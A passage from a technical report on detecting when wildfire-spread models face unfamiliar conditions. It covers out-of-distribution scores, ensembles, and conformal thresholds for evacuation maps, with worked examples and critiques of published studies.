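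In the earlier invented example, the forecast for strong winds depends on which law developers build into the model. The true rate of spread was 0.1u² metres a minute at a wind speed of u m/s, or 160 at 40 m/s, and the training winds reached only 18 m/s. If developers require spread to grow with the square of the wind speed and fit only the coefficient, the forecast at 40 m/s is 160. If they require spread to grow in direct proportion to wind speed, the best fit to the same data is 1.35u, and the forecast is 54, about two-thirds too low, even though the model follows its law exactly.

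Training on simulated extremes is similarly limited, because the simulator must represent the behaviour that makes those events extreme. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding physically plausible events from climate models, and FourCastNet's results on cyclones improved greatly when its training data included strong ones. Simulated firestorms could fill gaps in the fire record in the same way, but FARSITE, for example, cannot realistically simulate plume-dominated fires.

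Neither method gives the operator a measure of confidence by default. A physics-informed network can return a single perimeter, like an ordinary one, and a smooth, physically consistent perimeter may look more trustworthy than it is. The size of the penalty can show that a forecast breaks the chosen equation, which helps catch some errors, but this check would not catch a forecast that satisfies the wrong equation.

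## How software can measure that an input is unfamiliar

A learned model's forecast for an unfamiliar day can look like any other, so software has to check separately whether the day is unfamiliar. Most methods calculate a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often grade these methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a perfect method reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

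### Range checks

A range check compares each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data and returns a pass or a fail. It takes little computation, and the warning can include its cause, such as a wind stronger than any in the training data. For a physics-based fire model, the same check can use the documented validity range.

The check should include conditions that were held constant in training, which a developer could easily leave out because they never varied. In *A probabilistic approach to wildfire spread prediction*, Yu, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on simulated fires in the areas of two Californian wildfires, with the simulator's wind fixed at 5 m/s. The average winds they list for the real fires convert to about 10.5 and 8.3 m/s, so a check on wind would flag both fires.

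To catch an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values, software has to consider the inputs together.

### Distance from the training data

Suppose a model learned from fires on days when temperature and dryness tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. In the training record, each ranged from 3 standard deviations below its average to 3 above. A summer day that is 2 standard deviations hotter and 2 drier than average passes both range checks. So does a winter day that is 2 standard deviations colder and 2 drier than average, although cold days in the record were nearly always damp.

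The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For an input *x*, with training mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how the inputs vary together), its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two standardised inputs, *t* for temperature and *m* for dryness, with correlation *r*, this becomes

d² = (t² + m² − 2r·t·m) / (1 − r²)

The summer day gives (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36 = 4.4, and the winter day gives (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40.

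| | Summer day | Winter day |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +2 | −2 |
| Dryness | +2 | +2 |
| Range checks | Pass | Pass |
| Squared straight-line distance | 8 | 8 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4.4 | 40 |
| Share of days expected further out | 11% | 2 in a billion |

The last row assumes that temperature and dryness follow a joint normal distribution.

The Mahalanobis distance can mislead when the training data form separate groups. If a model learned from hot summer fires and cold winter fires with nothing in between, the average lies in the gap, and a mild spring day gets a low distance even though no training fire resembles it. Nearest-neighbour distance detects this because it measures how far the day is from, say, the 20th closest training example. But the result depends on how the developer scales the inputs. With wind in metres per second and elevation in metres, elevation would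 dominate.

Software can calculate either distance from a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. This is practical for satellite images, where single pixels mean little, but training may have discarded the information that would show an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, its features for the two almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The fire network that represented most AFSeq fires as similar to its training data may have lost information in the same way.

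Irrelevant inputs can also hide a real difference. For normally distributed data, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary day averages *k*, the number of inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2k). With two inputs, the winter day's 40 is far above the average of 2. If the model has 498 more inputs, all unrelated and ordinary on that day, the day's expected squared distance is 538. That is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the new average of 500, so the day barely stands out.

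Li and colleagues measured this effect on networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on others. A fire agency would have to choose the directions before it had any data from the unfamiliar fire.

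### The model's own output

The simplest output score is the top probability, max P(k | x), where a low value signals an unfamiliar input. This score can fail for the same reason as the reject option. The invented wind model was less confident on an ordinary day than in a windstorm beyond its record.

The energy score uses the size of the network's scores as well as the gaps between them:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

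Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101, but their energies are −3.1 and −103.1. High energy means that no answer scored highly, which the method treats as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The method misses unfamiliar inputs that still produce a high score. In a ReLU network, the leading score can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data, which lowers the energy and makes the input appear more familiar.

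Li and colleagues tested the top probability, energy and two similar scores on 14 image networks. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar photographs that contained several objects often scored like unfamiliar ones, because the networks divided probability among the objects. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from unfamiliar ones was about 0.6.

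### Noise in the outcome and lack of data

A 50% chance that a pixel will burn can mean two things. On a familiar day, it may mean that half of the similar pixels in the record burned, perhaps because gusts determined which ones did. On an unfamiliar day, it may mean only that the model has no relevant examples. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic. More examples of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

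Only epistemic uncertainty should rise because an input is unfamiliar. Noise depends on how fire behaves in the conditions, not on whether anyone has recorded them before. It can even be lower on an unfamiliar day than on a familiar one. For example, in a gale, a patch of very dry grass just downwind of a fire will almost certainly burn.

Straight-line regression shows the difference exactly. Suppose a modeller fits a fire's rate of spread to temperature and dryness on *n* training days, and the noise has variance σ². If the true relation is a straight line, the squared error of a new forecast averages about

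σ² + (σ²/n) · (1 + d²)

The first term is noise, which is the same every day. The rest comes from lack of data and grows with the squared Mahalanobis distance. With 100 training days, lack of data adds 0.054σ² on the summer day and 0.41σ² on the winter day, about 7.5 times as much.

With 10,000 training days, the ratio stays the same, but the winter day's extra error shrinks to 0.004σ², which is negligible compared with the noise. This figure is correct only if the same straight line holds in cold, dry weather. If dormant winter grass burns differently, the formula's result does not reflect that, no matter how many summer days the modeller adds.

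### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models. Developers usually train the same network several times from different random starting weights, or on different parts of the data, and run every copy on each new input. If p_i is the chance of burning from copy *i* and p̄ is the average, the uncertainty about whether the pixel burns splits into two parts:

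p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + average of (p_i − p̄)²

The first part estimates noise and the second measures disagreement. If three copies all give 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is noise. If they give 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the average and the total do not change, but disagreement accounts for 0.135 of the 0.25. A map of the average alone would show the same colour in both cases.

Running several networks takes several times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which the software runs repeatedly with random parts switched off. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and the software draws a new set of weights for each run.

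An ensemble can vary the inputs instead of the model. *A Neural Emulator for Uncertainty Estimation of Fire Propagation* (2023) describes fire simulations that each draw an uncertain value, such as a weather input, from a distribution. Together, the simulations produce a map of how likely the fire is to reach each place. The differences between simulations show how much the uncertain inputs affect the predictions, but they don't test whether the model suits those inputs.

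Ensembles miss errors that all their members share, like those the AI weather models made on record-breaking weather. Members trained on the same wet, windy days could all predict slow fire spread in a dry gale.

Li and colleagues object more generally that as familiar data accumulate, fewer models fit the data, so the members agree more, even on inputs unlike anything in the data. The researchers trained a simple classifier on fixed image features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. With more training images, that uncertainty shrank and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The 1/n in the regression formula also makes uncertainty shrink as data accumulate.

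The objection holds only if the data can settle the question. If temperature and dryness had a correlation of exactly 1 in the training data, no number of training days could separate their effects. Ensemble members could fit those days equally well and still disagree about a cold, dry day. An ensemble is therefore most useful when several explanations fit the data. It gives little warning when plentiful data support one explanation that fails in new conditions.

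### Density models and why they can rate foreign data as likely

A density model learns P(x), the distribution of the inputs themselves, and returns a probability density for each new input. Software can treat a low density as a sign of an unfamiliar day. A better density model isn't always a better detector, even though low density seems to match the definition of an out-of-distribution input.

Li and colleagues give an example with a single input. Familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0, and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar data peaks at 0, so it assigns a higher density to an unfamiliar value of 1 than to a familiar value of −2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong density model, centred far below 0, reaches 0.92 because it ranks values by how high they are. But nobody could choose that model without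 knowing that the unfamiliar values would be high.

Some generative image models have assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those in their training data. One reason is that, with many inputs, the point of highest density can be very untypical. With 100 independent, standardised, normally distributed inputs, density is highest when every input equals its average, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0. Real days would have a squared distance of around 100, and very rarely one below 60, because some of their inputs are always unusual.

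A sensor failure could produce such an input. Chakravarty (2025), in *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning*, standardises most inputs to a fire model and replaces missing values with zero. If the zeros are filled in after standardising, they equal the training average, and a day with no data would have the highest possible density. It would also look perfectly familiar by Mahalanobis distance. Software can guard against this by flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, and by checking directly for missing data.

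### Comparing earlier forecasts with the fire

Once a fire has burned for a few hours, software can compare earlier forecasts with what the fire did. This measures forecast error directly and works for both learned and physics-based models. It can also catch a change in fire behavior when the inputs look familiar, for example when houses start igniting other houses. Checks on the inputs can miss such a change.

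Suppose a model forecasts that a fire will spread at 12, 14 and 15 metres a minute over three successive hours, and crews measure 20, 24 and 27. If the model is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, the first hour's error is unremarkable, at 1.3 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. If the hourly errors are independent, the average error over three hours is 2.3 standard deviations from zero, which is stronger evidence that the fire's behaviour has changed. Often the errors aren't independent, because one wrong wind forecast would affect all three hours, and the evidence is then weaker.

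The comparison can't help with a fire's first forecast, and it reacts late to a sudden change such as a wind shift. It also depends on how often someone maps the fire. With one or two satellite passes a day, much of a fast run could be over before the software had anything to compare.

Correcting a forecast can erase the evidence that it was wrong. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching*, Shaddy, Qin and colleagues (2026) note that even the most sophisticated fire models deviate significantly from reality within one or two days. Their surrogate model can restart from an observed perimeter, which corrects the fire's position on the map. Unless the software also stores the difference between the old forecast and the new perimeter, the operator sees only the corrected map.

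A related check needs no observations. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) describes a surrogate that simulates flows of electrically conducting fluid both forwards and backwards in time. A forecast gets a high error score if running it backwards fails to return it to its starting point. After 5 and 10 steps, the score for one unfamiliar flow was higher than for any of 50 familiar flows, an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.88 at middle depths. The method may be harder to apply to fire, because fires that start in different places can leave similar burned areas.

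### What wildfire studies have measured

Wildfire researchers have mostly tested whether uncertainty is high where a forecast is wrong. Chakravarty compared Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network and an ensemble on the US fires in WildfireSpreadTS. Uncertainty was concentrated near the predicted perimeter, especially on larger fires. The outcome is most in doubt there on any day, so high uncertainty there does not show that the day's conditions are unfamiliar.

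Chakravarty also reports "buffer zones" of 20 to 60 metres for use in emergency planning. These are based on the distance between predicted and actual firelines in data with 375-metre pixels. As *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction* points out, distances smaller than a pixel are difficult to interpret, and no crew should treat them as a safety margin. All three methods were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error above 0.5. The weighted training loss may be part of the reason, since extra weight on burned pixels pushes probabilities up.

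*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification* compares an ensemble of three networks with a distilled student, a single network trained to predict how much the three networks' outputs differ. The student needs only one run per forecast. Within the burned area and about 1.4 kilometres around it, the student's uncertainty ranked wrong pixels above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.558 for the ensemble. The ensemble did better within 750 metres of the burned area.

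One explanation in the study for why the student outperformed its teacher is that distillation favours broader patterns over fine-grained disagreement. The scoring may also have helped the student, because both methods had to rank the errors of the ensemble's middle-scoring network, and the student was built on that network. Even the student's 0.629 is a weak result. The student might do worse on an unfamiliar fire, because its uncertainty is also a learned output and can extrapolate as badly as the forecast.

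The best result comes from forecasting fire danger, the chance that a wildfire occurs at a place on a given day. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* reports on neural networks trained on Mediterranean data from 2006 to 2019 and tested on data from 2021 and 2022. When a Bayesian neural network estimated both kinds of uncertainty, those estimates identified its wrong forecasts with an AUROC of 0.809. An ensemble that measured only disagreement reached 0.794, and a network that estimated only noise reached 0.658. Epistemic uncertainty therefore helped considerably to find errors.

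In the Bayesian network, the two kinds of uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.91, so maps of them would have looked much alike. In the most uncertain cases, the correlation was negative, which the study presents as a sign that the two measures carry different information there. Selecting cases by total uncertainty would produce some of that negative correlation by itself, because the total is the sum of the two, and a case with a high total and little of one kind must have a lot of the other. The results for longer forecasts are better evidence that the two differ, because noise increased from one day ahead to ten while epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same.

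Discarding the most uncertain 20% of forecasts raised the Bayesian network's combined score for precision and recall by 7.5%. But the discarded forecasts included a disproportionate share of the actual fires, so an agency could not simply ignore them. For example, the model's map showed fairly low danger, with high uncertainty, where a fire started near Madrid in July 2022. That fire burned 868 hectares. These results also come from a test set in which about a third of the examples are fires, whereas the full record has about 5 fires for every 10 million non-fires.

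A generative model turns random noise into a plausible fire map, so each run of the same trained network gives a different map. The diffusion model that Yu, Ghosh and colleagues trained had a mean squared error of 0.0067 against its simulator, compared with 0.0218 for a network of the same design that gave a single answer. Shaddy and colleagues trained a generative model on 140 simulations of US fires from 2023. It predicts when fire will reach each point in a square 3.2 kilometres across over the next three hours, and the variation between runs measures its uncertainty.

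That variation represents noise in the outcome. For example, Shaddy and colleagues leave fuel moisture out of the inputs, so the same inputs can lead to different fires. The runs should cover that range. But all the runs come from one set of weights, so on an unfamiliar day they could give similar results and still be wrong. A developer could also estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several generative models and comparing their ranges.

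None of these studies was designed to test unfamiliar fires. The danger study tested on later years, and the student study held out one year at a time. Their test fires may therefore have included some unfamiliar conditions, but neither study separated them out. The generative models were trained and tested on fires from the same simulators. Shaddy and colleagues also excluded fires that outgrew a 30-kilometre simulation area, so some of the fastest-growing fires were missing from both training and testing.

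### Current benchmark results

Researchers have tested novelty scores more outside fire research, with very uneven results. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) retrained networks that classify scanned documents, leaving out one document type each time. The Mahalanobis distance then detected the missing type with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

Detectors did much worse in a benchmark of networks that, like many fire models, predict quantities from data other than photographs. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on graph neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. The study held out groups of materials by chemistry or crystal structure, which gave 264 combinations of task, network and held-out group. The best detector, based on similarity to the nearest training example, had an average AUROC of 0.531. The study did not test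 ensembles.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar materials. No agency could do this in advance, but it shows whether a network's features contain the difference. For two of the five properties, the classifier averaged about 0.60 and sometimes came close to 1, so the features held information that the detectors missed. For the other three it stayed at 0.5, even when the materials clearly differed in composition. The networks' features no longer contained the difference, so no detector that used only those features could have found it. This is a reason to measure distance in a fire model's raw weather and fuel inputs as well.

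A faulty benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 for one detector, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents had been in the training data, and the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A fire agency could make the same mistake by testing a detector on the 2023 Canadian season if that season was already in the model's training data.

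### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Li and colleagues conclude that common detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They measure whether the network's features are unusual, using a distance in feature space, or whether its prediction is uncertain, using an output score. Li and colleagues consider this a flaw in the approach of using a model trained only on familiar data, so a better formula for the score would not fix it.

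Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not tell an operator whether the forecast will be wrong. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai well, so a warning there would have cast doubt on a good forecast. A forecast for a fire spreading from house to house in familiar weather can also fail without any warning.

Other research supports the distinction. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting errors. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves that when a model responds too weakly to a change, a detector that examines the model's predictions will, under certain conditions, accept one with a large error. A fire model that underreacts to wind would likewise predict an ordinary-looking perimeter in a gale, and a detector that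 checked only the perimeter would accept it.

In 111 of the materials benchmark's 264 combinations, the networks' errors were no larger on the held-out materials, so a missed detection there did little harm. In the other 153, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better the more the error grew. For the best detector, AUROC was about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the ratio of error on unfamiliar materials to error on familiar ones. But the size of the error increase explained 45% of the variation in that detector's results, so many large errors could still go unflagged.

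Balachandran says his findings complement the objection. Correcting the benchmark removed the worst failures, but across 19 corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples still outperformed every detector that had none. Some of the poor results in the literature may come from faulty tests, but the gap that Li and colleagues describe remains.

Software can also try to predict a model's errors directly. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, argue that a reliable classifier should accept inputs that differ from its training data if it classifies them correctly, and reject those it gets wrong, along with inputs that belong to none of its classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly calls for tests that combine familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which researchers usually evaluate separately. For fire, researchers would score a warning by whether it identifies bad forecasts,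 on ordinary and extreme days together. But software needs examples of past errors to learn to predict new ones, and there are few from the kinds of fire that are rare or absent in the model's training data.

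## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee, and when the guarantee lapses

A novelty score can flag an unusual input, but it doesn't show how wrong the forecast might be. Conformal methods use the model's past errors to set a range or threshold that limits how often the model misses. This limit is mathematically proven to hold for any model, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated, but the proof assumes that the next fire resembles the fires used to set the range or threshold.

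### From past errors to a range

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. In its simplest form, it turns a single forecast into a range. Developers set aside *n* past fires that the model did not train on, known as the calibration set, and record how far each forecast of a fire's speed was from the truth. For a range that should contain the true speed 90% of the time, they sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

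k = ⌈0.9 · (n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 fires, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 8 metres a minute, a forecast of 20 becomes a range of 12 to 28.

If the new fire's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked by size with the other 99, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the fires to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the joint probability of the data. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a fire in a record windstorm and 99 fires on moderate days usually are not, because the windstorm fire's error is more likely to be the largest. This simple method would still add and subtract 8 metres a minute from the prediction on the day of the windstorm.

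### A threshold for an evacuation map

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to other kinds of error, such as the share of a tumour that a model misses in a scan. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, 2026) applied the extended method to maps of where a fire will burn the next day. The preprint describes this as the first use of any conformal method for wildfire spread, though *Spatio-Temporal Wildfire Prediction using Multi-Modal Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had already used conformal prediction for the magnitude of Californian wildfires.

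The data were 18,545 US examples from 2012 to 2020, each a square of land 64 kilometres across with 1-kilometre pixels. Dayan trained three models on 70% of them. LightGBM, a tabular model, predicts each pixel separately. The other two, a small U-Net and a hybrid of a U-Net and a graph network, also use the surrounding pixels.

To calibrate a model, Dayan ran it on another 15% of the examples and kept the probabilities it gave to the *m* pixels that burned. Dayan sorted these from lowest to highest and used the one at position ⌈0.05 · (m + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The map flagged every pixel at or above it. With 999 burned pixels, the threshold would be the 50th lowest probability. A new burned pixel that is exchangeable with those 999 has a 5% chance of falling below it.

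The remaining 15% of the examples tested the result.

| Model | Fire pixels caught at a threshold of 0.5 | Calibrated threshold | Fire pixels caught after calibration | Share of map flagged after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 7% | 0.003 | 94.1% | 62.6% |
| U-Net | 39% | 0.002 | 94.7% | 14.9% |
| Hybrid | 72% | 0.022 | 94.8% | 15.1% |

All three models fell just short of 95%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over many possible calibration and test sets. Calibration sets the miss rate regardless of the model's quality, but a better model reaches that rate with a smaller zone. A model with no skill could catch 95% of the fire by flagging a random 95% of the map.

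Most of the improvement comes from abandoning 0.5, which is a poor threshold when few pixels burn. The hybrid probably did best at 0.5 because its training gave burned pixels eight times the weight, which raises the predicted probabilities. An agency could have used held-out data to lower the threshold without the theorem. The theorem's correction replaces *m* with *m* + 1, which makes almost no difference when there are many thousands of burned pixels.

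### What a 5% miss rate allows

Dayan puts the share of burned pixels at about 5%, but the preprint's own results imply less than 2%. At a threshold of 0.5, the U-Net flagged 0.7% of the map and caught 39% of the fire. If 5% of the map had burned, that 39% alone would have covered about 2% of the map, more than the U-Net flagged in total. A constant in the preprint's later calculations implies a share of about 1.3%. At that rate, the calibrated U-Net flags about 610 square kilometres of an average square to catch about 50 square kilometres of fire.

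Calibration guarantees the detection of at least 95% of fire pixels pooled across all fires, so large fires count for more than small ones. The preprint wrongly concludes that it guarantees the detection of at least 95% of fires. Suppose one fire burns 900 pixels and nine others burn 10 each. A threshold that catches all of the large fire but only half of each small one misses 45 of 990 pixels, or 4.5%, which is within the 5% allowed. In one of Dayan's example maps, the calibrated threshold caught 83% of the fire.

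The pixels also include ground that was already burning. *Next Day Wildfire Spread* (2021), which introduced the dataset, defines the target as all fire on the following day, not only new growth. Pixels that burn on both days are presumably easier to predict, so the miss rate on newly burning ground could be well above 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the pooling problem by treating each whole image as one case. If R is the average share missed per image at a given threshold, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

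(n · R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted miss rate. In their test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average miss rate was 9.87%. Dayan suggests this version for future work. It also shows how much data a separate guarantee for extreme fires would need. With α at 5%, the inequality can't hold for fewer than 19 cases, and with exactly 19 it holds only if the threshold misses nothing in any of them.

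### A random split hides the problem

Dayan randomly assigned examples to the training, calibration and test sets. This made the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so the test could not show what happens when conditions change. One fire could also appear in all three sets, because a fire that burns for ten days can supply ten examples.

Other studies separate their data more strictly. The original version of the dataset assigned whole weeks to each set, with a one-day gap between weeks, and *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026) kept that split. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* goes further and assigns whole fires, so that no fire appears in two sets. Dayan acknowledges that neighbouring pixels are correlated, which formally violates exchangeability. Because of this correlation, a thousand burned pixels from one windy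 afternoon provide far less evidence than a thousand independent observations would.

The invented wind model from earlier shows how the guarantee fails. At wind speeds up to 18 m/s, the limit of its record, the model never gives a probability of spread below 0.17, so any threshold calibrated on that record must be at least 0.17. On a dry day at 40 m/s, the model gives every pixel a probability of 0.0025, so the map flags nothing and the miss rate is 100%.

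*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), a paper on conformal methods for simulated environments, shows that when new data differ from the calibration data, the chance of a miss can rise by at most the total variation distance between their distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.3 between the calibration fires and the new ones, a 5% miss rate could become 35%. But nobody can measure the distance for a kind of fire that has not happened yet.

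*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) tests thresholds for finding 12 organs in CT scans, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. The thresholds worked on new scans from the same collection. On a second collection, which included many patients who had had surgery, the miss rate exceeded the limit for 7 of the 12 organs. The average miss rate for the duodenum rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the other five organs stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero, which flags the entire scan.

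Recalibrating on about 25 scans from the second collection restored a usable guarantee for six organs. A weaker version of the method needed 10 to 15 scans, but it controls only the overall average. Even with 25 scans, it let up to 17% of individual cases exceed the limit for some organs, and in the worst cases nearly the whole organ was missed. For wildfire, the equivalent would be 25 mapped fires of the new kind, which an agency facing the first such fire does not have.

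### Three zones, one of them empty

Dayan also tried to allow for changing conditions by dividing the map into three zones. Pixels with a high probability of fire go into EVACUATE, those with a low probability go into SAFE, and those in between go into MONITOR for a person to review. The method weights a missed fire pixel five times as heavily as a false alarm. It then widens the MONITOR zone in case the share of burning pixels is up to 10% higher or lower than in the calibration data.

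If 1.3% of pixels burned in the calibration data, that allowance covers only shares from about 1.2% to 1.4%. In the 12-hour forecast for Oregon's Bootleg fire described earlier, 16% of the nearby hexagons burned, about ten times the average for the Californian test fires.

It also addresses the less dangerous kind of change, in which the number of burning pixels changes but the model gives them the same spread of probabilities as before. The miss rate is calculated only over pixels that burn, so even if twice as many burn, the original threshold still misses 5% of them. The threshold fails when burning pixels receive lower probabilities than before, for example because embers carried the fire somewhere the model had rated unlikely to burn.

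Allowing for even a 10% change emptied the SAFE zone. The base threshold and the correction were both about 0.02, so the lower boundary fell to zero, and no pixel can have a probability below zero.

| Model | SAFE | MONITOR | EVACUATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| U-Net | 0% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| Hybrid | 0% | 85.2% | 14.9% |

The preprint reports that the three-zone method covers 100% of the fire, but MONITOR pixels count as covered. The method marks no pixels SAFE, so any model would score 100%. Dayan recognises the empty SAFE zone as a fundamental limitation and attributes it to the penalty for false alarms, which dominates the correction when fire is rare.

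### Giving more weight to similar fires

One repair gives more weight to calibration fires that resemble the new conditions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is how much more common its inputs are in the new conditions than in the old. They tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target of 90%. When they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary conformal ranges contained the truth only 82.2% of the time. Weighting restored this to 90.8%, or 91.0% when they had to estimate the weights.

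The method needs overlap between the old and new conditions. Suppose 5 of 100 calibration fires burned in strong wind, but 90% of fires in the coming season will. Each windy fire then gets a weight of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and each of the others about 0.1. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

and here it gives about 6, so the 100 fires provide about as much information as 6 would without weighting.

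The range may then be too wide to help anyone choose an evacuation route, even though it satisfies the guarantee. The method treats the new fire's error as infinite, because nobody knows it yet, and gives it a share of the total weight. For a windy fire, that share is 18/(100 + 18), or 15%. A 90% range can leave out only 10% of the weight, so it has to include the infinite error, and the forecast becomes "any speed". With 1,000 calibration fires in the same proportions, the share falls to 1.8% and the range is finite again.

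If no calibration fire burned in wind that strong, the ratio would require division by zero and the proof would not apply. Software can hide this problem by limiting the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated some weights with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. About 2% of the time, it assigned a probability of 100% that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped the probability at 99%. A fire agency that did the same would get a finite range for a record windstorm, even with no comparable fires in its calibration data. Estimating the weights also requires many examples of the new conditions, though not their outcomes, and one morning's weather is a single example.

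Weighting also requires that fire behave the same way under the same inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states this requirement, along with the need for an accurate likelihood ratio. When houses begin to ignite other houses, the same inputs lead to different fire behavior, and even perfect weights would not restore the guarantee.

### Adjusting the range as outcomes arrive

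Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop these assumptions and correct the range after each outcome. Their rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the miss rate used to set the range at step *t*, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next range, while a success narrows it slightly. The step size γ controls how large these adjustments are.

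With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045. After 23 misses in a row, α_t would fall below zero and the range would include every possible speed. If satellites map the fire once a day, that takes more than three weeks. With a step size of 0.05, it would take only three misses, but the ranges would swing between very wide and too narrow.

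Late outcomes slow the correction further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this problem, and *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its method to outcomes that arrive up to *D* steps late. The guarantee still holds, but constants in its error bounds grow by a factor of *D*. For hourly forecasts checked against one map a day, *D* could be 24. The extension is theoretical, and the paper's experiments used delays of at most one step.

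The adaptive guarantee also covers only the long-run average. With the settings above, the observed miss rate after *T* forecasts is within 181/*T* of the target. Reducing that margin to 10 percentage points takes 1,810 forecasts, or about five years of daily ones. This is a worst case, and Gibbs and Candès found much better results on stock prices, including during the 2008 financial crisis. But, as with calibration, a good average can hide failures on extreme days.

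*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested conformal methods on business data that spanned the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In validation, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer) ranged from 84% to 99.9% depending on the task, against a target of 90%. In the later test period, it ranged from 12% to 100%. An adaptive method restored average coverage, but its prediction sets became much less informative.

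## Where the warning is lost between the model and the operator

A novelty score or a conformal range can help only if the operator sees it. Forecasting software cleans the inputs, combines several results and simplifies the output before drawing the map. Each step has a good reason, but any of them can remove the sign that the day is unusual. Even if the sign reaches the screen, an operator who has watched the model succeed for months may not act on it.

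### One gale, step by step

The invented wind model was trained on a record of wind speeds up to 18 m/s. Suppose the wind reaches 40 m/s on a dry afternoon, and a forecasting program takes its readings from two stations near the fire. The wind has broken the instrument at one station, and the other reports 40 m/s. The program runs five copies of the model, each trained on a different part of the record.

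| Step | Before | After | What the operator can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps with the training average | No reading | 6 m/s | Nobody measured the wind at this station |
| Clip to the training range | 40 m/s | 18 m/s | The wind is beyond the record |
| Average the five copies | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.17, 0.86 | 0.24 | The copies disagree |
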